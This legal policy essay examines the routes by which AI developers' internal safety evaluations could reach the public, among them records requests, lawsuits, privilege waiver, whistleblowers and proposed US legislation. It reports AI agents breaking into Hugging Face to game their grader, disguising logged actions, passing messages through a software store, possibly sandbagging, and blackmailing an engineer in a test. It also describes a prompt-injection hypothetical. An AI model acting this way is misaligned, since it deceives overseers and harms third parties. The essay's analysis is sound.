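The Court of Justice has reconciled the access regulation with other confidentiality rules before. In *Commission v EnBW* (2014), an energy company wanted documents from a cartel investigation. The court said that neither set of rules had priority and that the Commission should apply each consistently with the other. It let the Commission presume, without examining each document, that releasing any document in the file would cause harm. The Commission could ask for the same presumption for the AI Office's files,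 and its case would be strongest during an investigation of a developer.

EU rules on medicines are more open. In *PTC Therapeutics v European Medicines Agency* (2020), a drug company tried to stop the agency from releasing a clinical trial report. The court held that the agency did not have to presume such reports confidential, and that the company had not shown specifically how release would harm it. A model evaluation resembles a clinical trial report in that the company writes it and a regulator uses it to judge safety. But the medicines agency wanted to release the report, whereas the Commission might prefer to withhold an evaluation to keep an AI developer's cooperation.

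The EU courts have dealt with a request about AI. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, asked for documents on iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project that included software meant to detect whether travellers were lying. In 2021 the General Court found that the agency managing the project should have considered releasing more of the documents, but allowed it to withhold commercially sensitive parts. Breyer argued that the public needed to debate such technology before governments used it, but the court did not think this need outweighed the companies' interests. He lost his appeal in 2023.

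He would have had a stronger case if the documents had concerned pollution. EU law assumes that the public interest overrides commercial interests when the information requested is about emissions into the environment. In 2019 the General Court relied on that rule to overturn a refusal to release unpublished studies of the weedkiller glyphosate. The AI Act has no similar rule for test results that show a model is dangerous.

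People who want a developer's safety report may also have limited time to ask for it. Article 78 requires the authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. The access regulation covers only documents the Commission holds, so a request made after deletion will yield nothing.

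## How else could internal evaluations come out?

Even after a regulator deletes its copy of an evaluation, the developer usually still has the original. Someone who sues the developer can demand it without making a records request. An employee can leak it, a hacker can steal it, or the developer can publish it. Outsiders can sometimes repeat the test themselves.

### Lawsuits

In discovery, each side of a US civil lawsuit can demand documents from the other. Under the federal rules, a request can cover anything relevant to a claim or defence, as long as it is not privileged and is worth the cost of producing. Lawyers can also question employees under oath. A plaintiff who says a chatbot gave dangerous advice could ask for the tests in which the developer looked for such advice, along with the logs and staff emails about the results. These requests can be very large. In a copyright case,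 a judge upheld an order that OpenAI give news organisations 20 million ChatGPT logs, according to *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*.

The public does not see the documents at this stage. The judge usually approves a protective order, which lets a company mark documents confidential and limits who may read them. If the parties are competitors, the order may restrict the most sensitive documents to outside lawyers and experts. Apple, for example, is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used former employees to get secret information. In October 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents quickly (Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*). A document normally becomes public only if a party files it in court or uses it at trial, and the judge declines to seal it.

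This can take decades, as it did at the chemical company 3M. In 1997, 3M asked one of its chemists, Kris Hansen, to check a strange result from an outside laboratory, which had found a contaminant in Red Cross blood samples from the general population. *Toxic Gaslighting* (Lerner and Sakaguchi, 2024) recounts that Hansen's team tested more blood and confirmed that the contaminant was PFOS, a chemical that 3M made. Her bosses later halted her work.

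3M told the EPA in 1998 that it had found PFOS in the general population's blood, but much of its research stayed private. In 2006 it paid the EPA about $1.5 million for filing chemical reports late or not at all, violations it had found in an audit and disclosed itself. Minnesota's attorney general sued 3M in 2010, obtained its internal documents in discovery, and published many of them after the case settled for $850 million in 2018. State officials can use the same method against AI developers. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 (*Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC*, 2026).

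Research by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, came out sooner. In a 2020 study, Meta's scientists found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. School districts suing Meta and other social media companies obtained documents about the study in discovery. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that the unredacted filings accuse Meta of ending the research because it disliked the findings. Meta says it halted a flawed pilot, according to Particle.news' *Unredacted Filings Allege Meta Shelved Study Showing Mental Health Gains*. Readers of the filings could not easily judge between these accounts, because the school districts' lawyers had chosen which passages to quote.

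A recent ruling shows how a judge might treat hazardous material from an AI company. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, victims, their families and the provincial government sued OpenAI, which fought to keep the shooter's ChatGPT conversations sealed. On December 3, a federal judge in California found that OpenAI had not shown compelling reasons to seal them and ordered their release on December 8. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she allowed only narrow redactions, including for advice on making weapons. The conversations were not evaluations, but a judge could treat a test log the same way, sealing the prompts that made a model fail and disclosing that it failed.

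A lawsuit reveals only what is relevant to its claims. When Elon Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission, the judge told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The public heard about OpenAI's internal disputes and a co-founder's private journal, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, before the judge dismissed Musk's claims. A developer can also settle before the most damaging documents reach the public.

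### Losing a privilege by helping a regulator

A company can refuse to hand over privileged documents in discovery. But if it voluntarily shows them to a regulator, it usually waives the privilege against everyone else. Courts reason that the attorney-client privilege exists so that people can speak openly to their lawyers, and that a client who shares those conversations with outsiders no longer needs it.

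Companies have asked courts to recognise "selective waiver", which would let them share a document with the government and still withhold it from everyone else. The telephone company Qwest tried this after giving about 220,000 pages of privileged material to the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Although Qwest had confidentiality agreements with both agencies, a federal appeals court ruled in 2006 that investors suing the company could have the documents (Cahill, *In re Qwest Communications Int'l. Sec. Litigation*, 2006).

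In another case, documents remained privileged after they were stolen but lost that protection when they were voluntarily disclosed. An employee of Marc Toberoff, a lawyer for the heirs of Superman's creators, took confidential documents and sent them to the heirs' opponent, DC Comics. Toberoff asked federal prosecutors to investigate and gave them the documents in response to a subpoena. The prosecutors promised not to share the documents with outsiders "except as may be required by law or court order" (Holland & Knight, 2012). DC Comics then demanded everything he had given them. In *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Toberoff had waived the privilege. Nine other federal appeals courts had already rejected selective waiver, which lets a party disclose documents to the government and still keep them privileged against others. Only the Eighth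 Circuit had accepted it, according to *Court Rejects Selective Waiver Doctrine for Privileged Materials* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012).

Suppose a developer's lawyers commission a red-teaming report, and the developer voluntarily gives it to CAISI. A FOIA exemption might keep a reporter from getting CAISI's copy, but an injured customer could still get the developer's copy in discovery because the developer had waived the privilege by sharing it. A federal evidence rule usually limits such a waiver to what the company disclosed, so the lawyers' other papers could stay privileged. The 2015 cybersecurity act prevents waiver for the threat information it covers. Most internal evaluations, however, are ordinary product tests and were never privileged.

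### Demands from legislators and regulators

A congressional committee can subpoena an evaluation if it needs the information to consider legislation. Committees decide for themselves whether to respect attorney-client privilege, and they can publish what they receive. A reporter cannot use FOIA to get a committee's files, so the public depends on the committee's members to release them.

After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, a House committee obtained Boeing's internal records. In 2020 it revealed that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when the plane's flight-control software activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. A committee could expose a dangerous AI test in the same way, but only if its leaders wanted to investigate and the company cooperated. If a company refuses a subpoena, Congress may need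 a long court case to enforce it.

Regulators can demand records too. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children. By law, the FTC cannot publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information it gets this way, but it can publish combined findings. Officials may therefore read details of individual tests that the public never sees.

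### Employees who come forward

An employee can reveal an evaluation that no litigant or regulator knows to ask for. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager leaving Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to the SEC, Congress and *The Wall Street Journal*. The documents included research suggesting that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies.

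Federal law protects employees from retaliation if they report possible securities violations to the SEC, and companies may not use confidentiality agreements to stop them from reporting. A 2016 law also protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Neither law gives an employee a general right to send an evaluation to a newspaper. An AI model can also be dangerous without its developer breaking any law, in which case these protections may not apply. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers, but the public cannot request their reports.

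Legal protection may not persuade people to speak. Hansen first spoke publicly about her work at 3M in 2024, 27 years after the blood tests. The same year, OpenAI dropped exit terms that could have cost former employees their vested shares if they criticised the company.

### Reports to investors

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, so it must now report regularly to investors. A listed US company must describe the main risks to its business and disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. It does not have to attach its test results or disclose everything investors want to know. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors could not use a central antifraud rule to sue a company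 for pure silence, but only for an omission that made a statement misleading.

A developer could have this problem if it warned investors that a model *might* help hackers when its tests had already shown that it did. Something similar happened at Google. In 2018, the company discovered that a flaw in its Google+ social network had exposed users' private data. An internal memo warned that disclosure could attract regulators, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. An appeals court let investors sue in 2021, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. However, people learned about the memo from *The Wall Street Journal*, not from Alphabet's reports.

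Investors who suspect a misleading statement may struggle to prove it, because federal law generally pauses discovery in securities lawsuits until a judge decides that the complaint is strong enough. Before suing, however, shareholders with a proper purpose can inspect board minutes and materials given to directors under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated. These might include a presentation about an evaluation, but probably not the full test logs, and the company can insist on confidentiality.

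### Theft and intrusion

A thief could take an entire evaluation but might have little interest in its safety findings. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about the design of its technology. The company told its staff but not the public, and *The New York Times* broke the news more than a year later. In 2026, federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room to capture confidential discussions of the company's technology (Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*). The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

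If stolen material reaches a journalist, the company may not be able to stop its publication. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected broadcasters who aired an illegally recorded call about a public issue, because they had played no part in recording it. But someone who steals an evaluation can keep it secret, sell it or alter it before passing it on.

The thief can even be the model being tested. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that they did so mainly to learn how an automated scorer graded their hacking test, so that they could trick it. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, also found that the agents had already worked out how to generate the answers.

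### What companies publish by choice

Developers often publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities, tests and safeguards. These cards can include unflattering results. Anthropic reported in its 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 that the model often tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional test scenario. But the developer chooses what to include, apart from the summaries that laws such as SB 53 require.

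OpenAI published much more about the Hugging Face attack. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were involved and promised a technical report. It released a 37-page report on August 26, the same day the outside investigators published a 91-page analysis, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI's report included facts that could hurt it in court. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents using a software store as a message board. They advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, other staff discovered that agents had taken control of the store. OpenAI took it offline and resumed hacking tests two days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days, but OpenAI did not connect it to its agents until July 20.

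Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about this attack, and similar ones by Anthropic's models, only because the companies chose to reveal them. This is less true of OpenAI, because the victim, Hugging Face, had already announced the intrusion on July 16, which gave OpenAI more reason to give its own account. A developer would be under less pressure to disclose a dangerous test result that had no outside victim.

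The two August reports also left gaps. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents and left out examples of their messages that its staff had shown at a security conference earlier that month. The outside investigators quoted some messages and described the instructions, which told agents to attack each target only through a specified weakness. OpenAI made the investigators redact some details about how it had trained and used the main model.

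The investigators had also agreed with OpenAI to answer only seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. They did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether it had responded well. Hugging Face could pursue those questions in discovery if it sued.

Even the complete logs might not have settled every question. Wijk and colleagues reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 7 percent contained actions the agents had disguised. The disguised actions they found were small, obvious trials, but they could not rule out better forgeries. A court or whistleblower could therefore release an authentic company record that the model had falsified.

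Voluntary publication can still be much faster than the alternatives. In its suit over the secret White House framework, Protect Democracy points out that the public got both reports within about six weeks of the attack. Many of 3M's documents took about two decades to become public.

### Repeating the test

Anyone with access to a released model can test it without the developer's records. A security researcher could give the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, hacking tasks like those OpenAI used. The results might differ from OpenAI's because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for its own test, and developers can change a model after release. If a developer lets people download a model, researchers can keep testing the same version.

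Outsiders cannot do this with a model that only its developer uses. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, and most of the rest ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The investigators could not query that model even while working at OpenAI, so they had to rely on its logs.

### Evaluators at public universities

A developer might ask a professor at a state university to test its model. The state's public records law could then cover the professor's test results, draft reports and emails with the company. These laws generally do not apply to private universities.

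In 2015, the campaign group US Right to Know used records requests to obtain emails from Kevin Folta, a University of Florida scientist who had promoted genetically modified crops. The emails showed that Monsanto had given $25,000 to support his public outreach. Similar requests could reveal who pays an AI evaluator, or whether a developer asked for changes to a report.

Many states exempt some research records or trade secrets from disclosure. In 2013, a California appeals court let the University of California withhold researchers' communications about a study of the egg industry, partly because release could discourage frank discussion. A developer could also have professors work on its computers so that the university never held the results.

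### Which routes could expose the most?

The following ranking is by how much of one evaluation each route could make public, not by how often this happens:

1. Litigation could expose the most, because a plaintiff can demand the logs, results and staff discussions together, then question the people who wrote them. Much of this would become public only in a case that reached trial or a major ruling.
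2. A legislative subpoena could bring out nearly as much, and the committee could publish it without a judge's permission. It ranks lower because committees seldom examine one company's tests in such detail. Most regulators' demands would reveal less to the public.
3. A whistleblower could release complete documents, including ones that nobody else knew to request, but only those the employee could open and copy.
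4. A thief could take as much as a whistleblower, but has less reason to show the public the safety findings.
5. Voluntary publication can include detailed results and quotations from logs, but the developer can hold back the parts that matter most.
6. A public university might release an evaluator's draft and emails, but it would usually hold only the part of the testing that its staff did.
7. Retesting could reproduce a headline result for a released model, but it would not reveal what the developer knew or when.
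8. A securities filing would probably reveal the least, perhaps a sentence saying that a model has a dangerous ability, with no account of the test that found it.

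## Could a confidentiality rule survive a records request?

A legislature can write a rule that lets an agency refuse every request for an AI developer's evaluation, as Congress has already done for cyber threat information. But such a rule protects the evaluation only in the offices it binds, and it does not prevent a lawsuit or a leak. Legislators also have to decide how much secrecy a developer gets and what it owes the public in return.

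### Keeping requesters and litigants out

The most direct choice is a named exemption, a statutory provision that specifically bars agencies from releasing the developer's report. The developer then knows how an agency will answer a request before it shares anything. The agency does not have to show that the report is commercial information or that release would cause harm.

Agencies can choose not to use an ordinary FOIA exemption, so a developer would want the confidentiality statute to forbid release outright. The statute must also override state and local records laws if state or local officials will hold copies. Under such a ban, the public loses access to the harmless parts of the report along with the dangerous ones, and a requester cannot argue that a particular page should be released.

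Protecting documents in lawsuits requires a different clause, which says that a company does not waive legal privilege by sharing a document with an agency. Banks have had such a clause since 2006, so a bank can give its regulator a privileged memo and still withhold it from customers who sue. The clause did not name the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010, and banks worried about giving the bureau privileged documents until Congress added it to the clause in 2012.

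A similar clause for AI would deprive the public of little information, because without it a well-advised developer would keep a privileged report to itself. However, the clause preserves only existing privilege. Most test reports are not privileged, so an injured customer could usually still demand the developer's copy.

### Limits on the secrecy

Minnesota separates auditors' papers from monitoring data, and an AI law could similarly protect engineers' analysis but not their results. The public would get the measurements, and engineers could still write frankly about causes and blame. But analysis and results are harder to separate in AI. Suppose a model completes 12 of 40 hacking tasks, and the engineers suspect that it recognised the test and did badly on purpose. Their suspicion is analysis, so the rule would protect it, and anyone who saw only the score would think the model safer than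 its developer does. The law could require developers to release such doubts with the score. It would also need an exception to disclosure for logs that attackers could use as instructions.

A time limit suits commercial secrets, because developers replace their models so often that a competitor learns little from a two-year-old test. It suits hazardous material less well, because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may defeat its successor's, and instructions for making a pathogen do not go out of date. Officials could review hazardous material before releasing it. Even a short period of secrecy can hurt an injured person, because many states allow only two or three years to sue, although some states count that time from when the person discovers the cause of the injury.

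The law could also end the protection if the developer fails to fix the problem, as Texas does for audits. Developers often cannot remove a dangerous ability completely, so the law would have to require reasonable steps, such as adding a filter or delaying release. In Texas, a judge or hearing officer decides during a case whether the company acted, which does not help a reporter who is not involved in one. An AI law would need to let the agency decide whether the developer acted when someone requests the report. But the condition gives engineers a reason to describe a serious flaw as a minor one. And if the developer fixes the flaw, people who used the model earlier may never learn about it.

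A mandatory public summary gives people some information without a request. Anthropic's public statement about a speed-up of less than "a factor of 2" shows how little an accurate summary can reveal. A form with fixed entries, such as the model version, the number of attempts, the number of successes and any repair, would leave less room for uninformative summaries. Readers would still need to know how the test worked. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. The summary would also need the bank-style clause, because publishing part of a privileged report can waive the privilege for the rest.

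### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. In NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers describe an incident on a form with a detachable strip for their name and contact details. Analysts read the report and may telephone with questions. They then return the strip as proof of filing, remove other identifying details,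 and can add the report to a public, searchable database.

The FAA has promised not to use these reports in enforcement, except for those about accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on with names. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it can still record it, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot reported to NASA within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the pilot had no other violation in the past five years.

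NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports, recently about 100,000 a year. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. A FOIA request poses little threat to the system, because NASA keeps no names to release and already publishes many of the reports.

Collecting warnings does not guarantee that anyone acts on them. Pilots had been reporting close calls with helicopters near Washington's Reagan airport for years before an Army helicopter and an airliner collided there in January 2025, killing 67 people. Researchers also cannot use the database to measure how common a problem is, because people choose what to report and NASA's analysts fully process only some of the reports they receive.

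NASA had more trouble when it tried to keep safety data secret. In 2007 it refused the Associated Press's FOIA request for the results of a separate telephone survey of about 24,000 pilots, partly because releasing them might reduce public confidence in airlines and hurt their business. After a public outcry and a congressional hearing, NASA released an edited version on December 31.

Removing names would not work as well for AI evaluations. Tens of thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a test's date and scores could identify the developer. The method suits individual employees better. If an engineer reported that a company had ignored a dangerous result, an intermediary could conceal the engineer's identity even if everyone could guess the company.

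### Hospitals that report their errors

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects reports of medical errors instead of removing names from them. Congress passed it after the Institute of Medicine estimated in 1999 that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 patients a year in US hospitals. A hospital can send its reports and analyses of errors to a patient safety organisation, which must certify to the federal health department that it meets the act's requirements.

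With narrow exceptions, litigants cannot obtain this material or use it in evidence, and requesters cannot get it under FOIA or any similar state or local law. The hospital can make certain disclosures, for example to the Food and Drug Administration, without losing the privilege. The act does not protect a patient's medical record or information that the hospital keeps separately from its safety reporting. If a nurse gives the wrong dose, the patient's lawyer can get the chart that shows it, but not the hospital's analysis of why it happened.

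The federal health department's inspector general found in 2019 that 59 percent of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and almost all of those hospitals found it valuable. ECRI, which runs one of the largest, collected more than two million reports in about ten years. But these organisations can study only what hospital staff notice and report. In 2012 the inspector general found that hospitals' own reporting systems captured only about 14 percent of the harm that Medicare patients suffered.

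The privilege can also protect records from a regulator. In 2012 an Illinois appeals court let the pharmacy chain Walgreens withhold reports of medication errors from the state agency that licenses pharmacists.

Courts have been less willing to protect reports that state law requires. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), Kentucky's Supreme Court held that the act did not cover incident information that state rules required hospitals to record. Two years later, the same court let hospitals protect such reports if they had met the state's requirements in another way. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court gave a patient's family access to incident reports that the state required, relying partly on a right of access in the state constitution.

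An AI law modelled on the 2005 act would probably lead to the same dispute. California already requires developers to assess some risks and summarise the results, so a plaintiff could argue that a test report was required by law and was therefore not protected safety work. Legislators could avoid years of litigation by specifying which required reports the privilege covers.

### Leaving the report with a private reviewer

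Patient safety organisations also show how a private body can hold the records so that no agency has a copy to release. An AI law could let a licensed reviewer keep the full evaluation report and tell the government only whether the developer passed. Under *Forsham*, officials could inspect the report without making it an agency record, as long as they did not take a copy.

Leaving the report with an outside reviewer would protect it from FOIA without any exemption, but officials would have less evidence. If a model caused harm a year later, they would have to ask the reviewer for its files, and by then it might have closed or discarded them. The law would need to specify how long the reviewer must keep the files and who takes them over if it closes. It would also have to avoid making the reviewer a government records contractor, because FOIA can reach such a contractor's files.

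An injured person could still subpoena the reviewer, since keeping a document out of government files does not make it privileged. Hackers might also target the reviewer, especially if it held evaluations from several developers.

### What the FRONTIER Act would protect

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines a private reviewer with reports to the government. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan sponsored the bill with four colleagues. It went to two House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

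The bill would require every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it was following its own published safety framework. As in Illinois, the developer could make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid notes or copies. The developer would publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. Under the audit rules, officials would get only that version, but the bill's general rule on redactions would also require the developer to send an unredacted copy to the Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security.

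The largest developers would also need a licensed "independent verification organization". The requirement would cover companies that, over three years, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. At least every six months, the verifier would judge whether the developer was adequately limiting catastrophic risk. It would send its full report to the developer and the Under Secretary. In an earlier discussion draft, an expanded CAISI would have run this scheme, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

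Within 30 days, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the verifier's report, with reasons for the redactions. The US attorney general and participating state attorneys general, but not reporters or injured people, could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they thought too broad.

The FRONTIER Act exempts the verifier's reports, summaries and supporting materials from FOIA once the Under Secretary has them. The exemption has no time limit, but it may have a technical flaw. Since 2009, any new statute that creates a FOIA exemption has had to cite Exemption 3 specifically, and the bill cites only FOIA as a whole. In 2020 cases about gun-tracing data that involved a similar omission, the federal appeals court in San Francisco enforced the citation rule, while the one in New York held that Congress's clear intention was enough. Congress could fix the flaw by adding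 the citation. Otherwise, a requester in California would have a serious argument that the exemption doesn't apply, though Commerce could still rely on Exemption 4.

Copies held by states are a bigger problem. Participating state attorneys general could receive the verifier's reports, but the bill exempts the reports only from FOIA, which does not apply to states. The bill would override many state AI laws but leave general laws in force, presumably including public records laws. A reporter could therefore ask each participating state for its copy, and whether the state had to release it would depend on that state's exemptions. Both the 2005 patient safety act and the cybersecurity sharing act avoid this problem by overriding state records laws.

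The bill's FOIA exemption also leaves out other sensitive filings that developers would send Commerce: incident reports, regular summaries of risks from models they use internally, and unredacted copies of some documents they had published with redactions, including the yearly audit reports. The Under Secretary would only have to limit access to the incident reports and risk summaries. California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports and assessments of internal use by name, so developers would have weaker protection for them at the federal level.

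If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, the verifier would have seven days to send Commerce and the developer a supplemental report. The bill requires developers to publish the regular reports but not these supplements, so the public could go on reading a reassuring summary for months after officials had learned that it was wrong.

The bill does not make reports privileged in lawsuits, so an injured person could demand one from the developer or the verifier. It also has no clause on waiver. If a developer gave a verifier a privileged memo on demand, it might have to argue in a later lawsuit that it had not waived the privilege, because the law required the disclosure.

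Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but objects that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. Developers and verifiers would have to keep each report and its supporting materials for at least five years, but that would not help if the engineers had never kept a proper log of the test.

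### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, *Politico* published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Critics then focused on who would evaluate developers and who could stop a dangerous model. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would require outside evaluators but let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that the evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

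Hashim does not discuss how the draft would treat confidential reports or records requests. But Bullock's objection would apply more strongly to any law that left the full report with a private evaluator. If the evaluator did careless work to please its client, officials would have no copy to check for mistakes.

In the earlier policy framework behind the draft, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers test for four kinds of risk and publish a summary of the results. It also proposed that following a federal law should not by itself give a company immunity, so an injured person could still sue under state law and seek the developer's records, unless another rule made those records privileged.

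Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has promised to change its draft AI safety bill after safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company shows lawmakers what it is asking for when it circulates a bill.

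### One report under two laws

Suppose a developer tests an AI agent that answers a company's email. Testers hide instructions in incoming messages to make the agent send them bank details, and it obeys in 18 of 200 trials. Their report, dated May 10, includes the hidden text and an analysis of why it worked. They recommend delaying the launch for six weeks to build a filter. The developer launches on June 1 without the filter. In September, a thief uses the same trick on a payroll firm and steals a worker's wages.

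Under a sealed design, the developer gives the report to a certified private reviewer. The whole report is privileged in lawsuits and exempt from every records law, with no time limit. The developer does not have to publish anything or tell the government the result.

Under a layered design, the developer has 30 days to file the full report with a federal agency and publish the number of trials, the result and the state of any repair. Filing the report does not waive any protection. The agency withholds the hidden text for as long as it would still work on a product in use. The analysis and recommendation are privileged and exempt for three years, but the developer loses both protections if it has not started a repair within 60 days, as in this example.

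| | Sealed design | Layered design |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Nothing from the report | The result by June 9; the analysis and recommendation on request after July 9, if the agency finds that no repair had started |
| Regulator | Nothing, unless the developer volunteers it | The full report by June 9 |
| Injured worker | Testimony about what the engineers knew, and business records kept outside the report | The result, analysis and recommendation; probably the hidden text, under a protective order |

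Under the layered design, the regulator has almost three months to press for a repair before the theft. The payroll firm could also read the published result and decide not to use the agent. Under the sealed design, the worker might still find a manager's email discussing the launch, but only after suing, and only if the manager had not put the discussion in the protected report.

The developer would know all this when it planned the test. Under the layered design, it might run 20 trials instead of 200, or tell its engineers to leave out recommendations. The agency could set a minimum number of trials, but it would have more trouble making engineers write frankly. Engineers might be franker under the sealed design, though in this example the developer ignored their advice.

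If the developer had started building the filter on July 1, the layered design would have kept the analysis and recommendation secret for three years. The worker could still have used the published result to show that the developer knew about the weakness before the theft. The thief could have read it too, but without the hidden text he would have learned only that the trick worked about 9 percent of the time.
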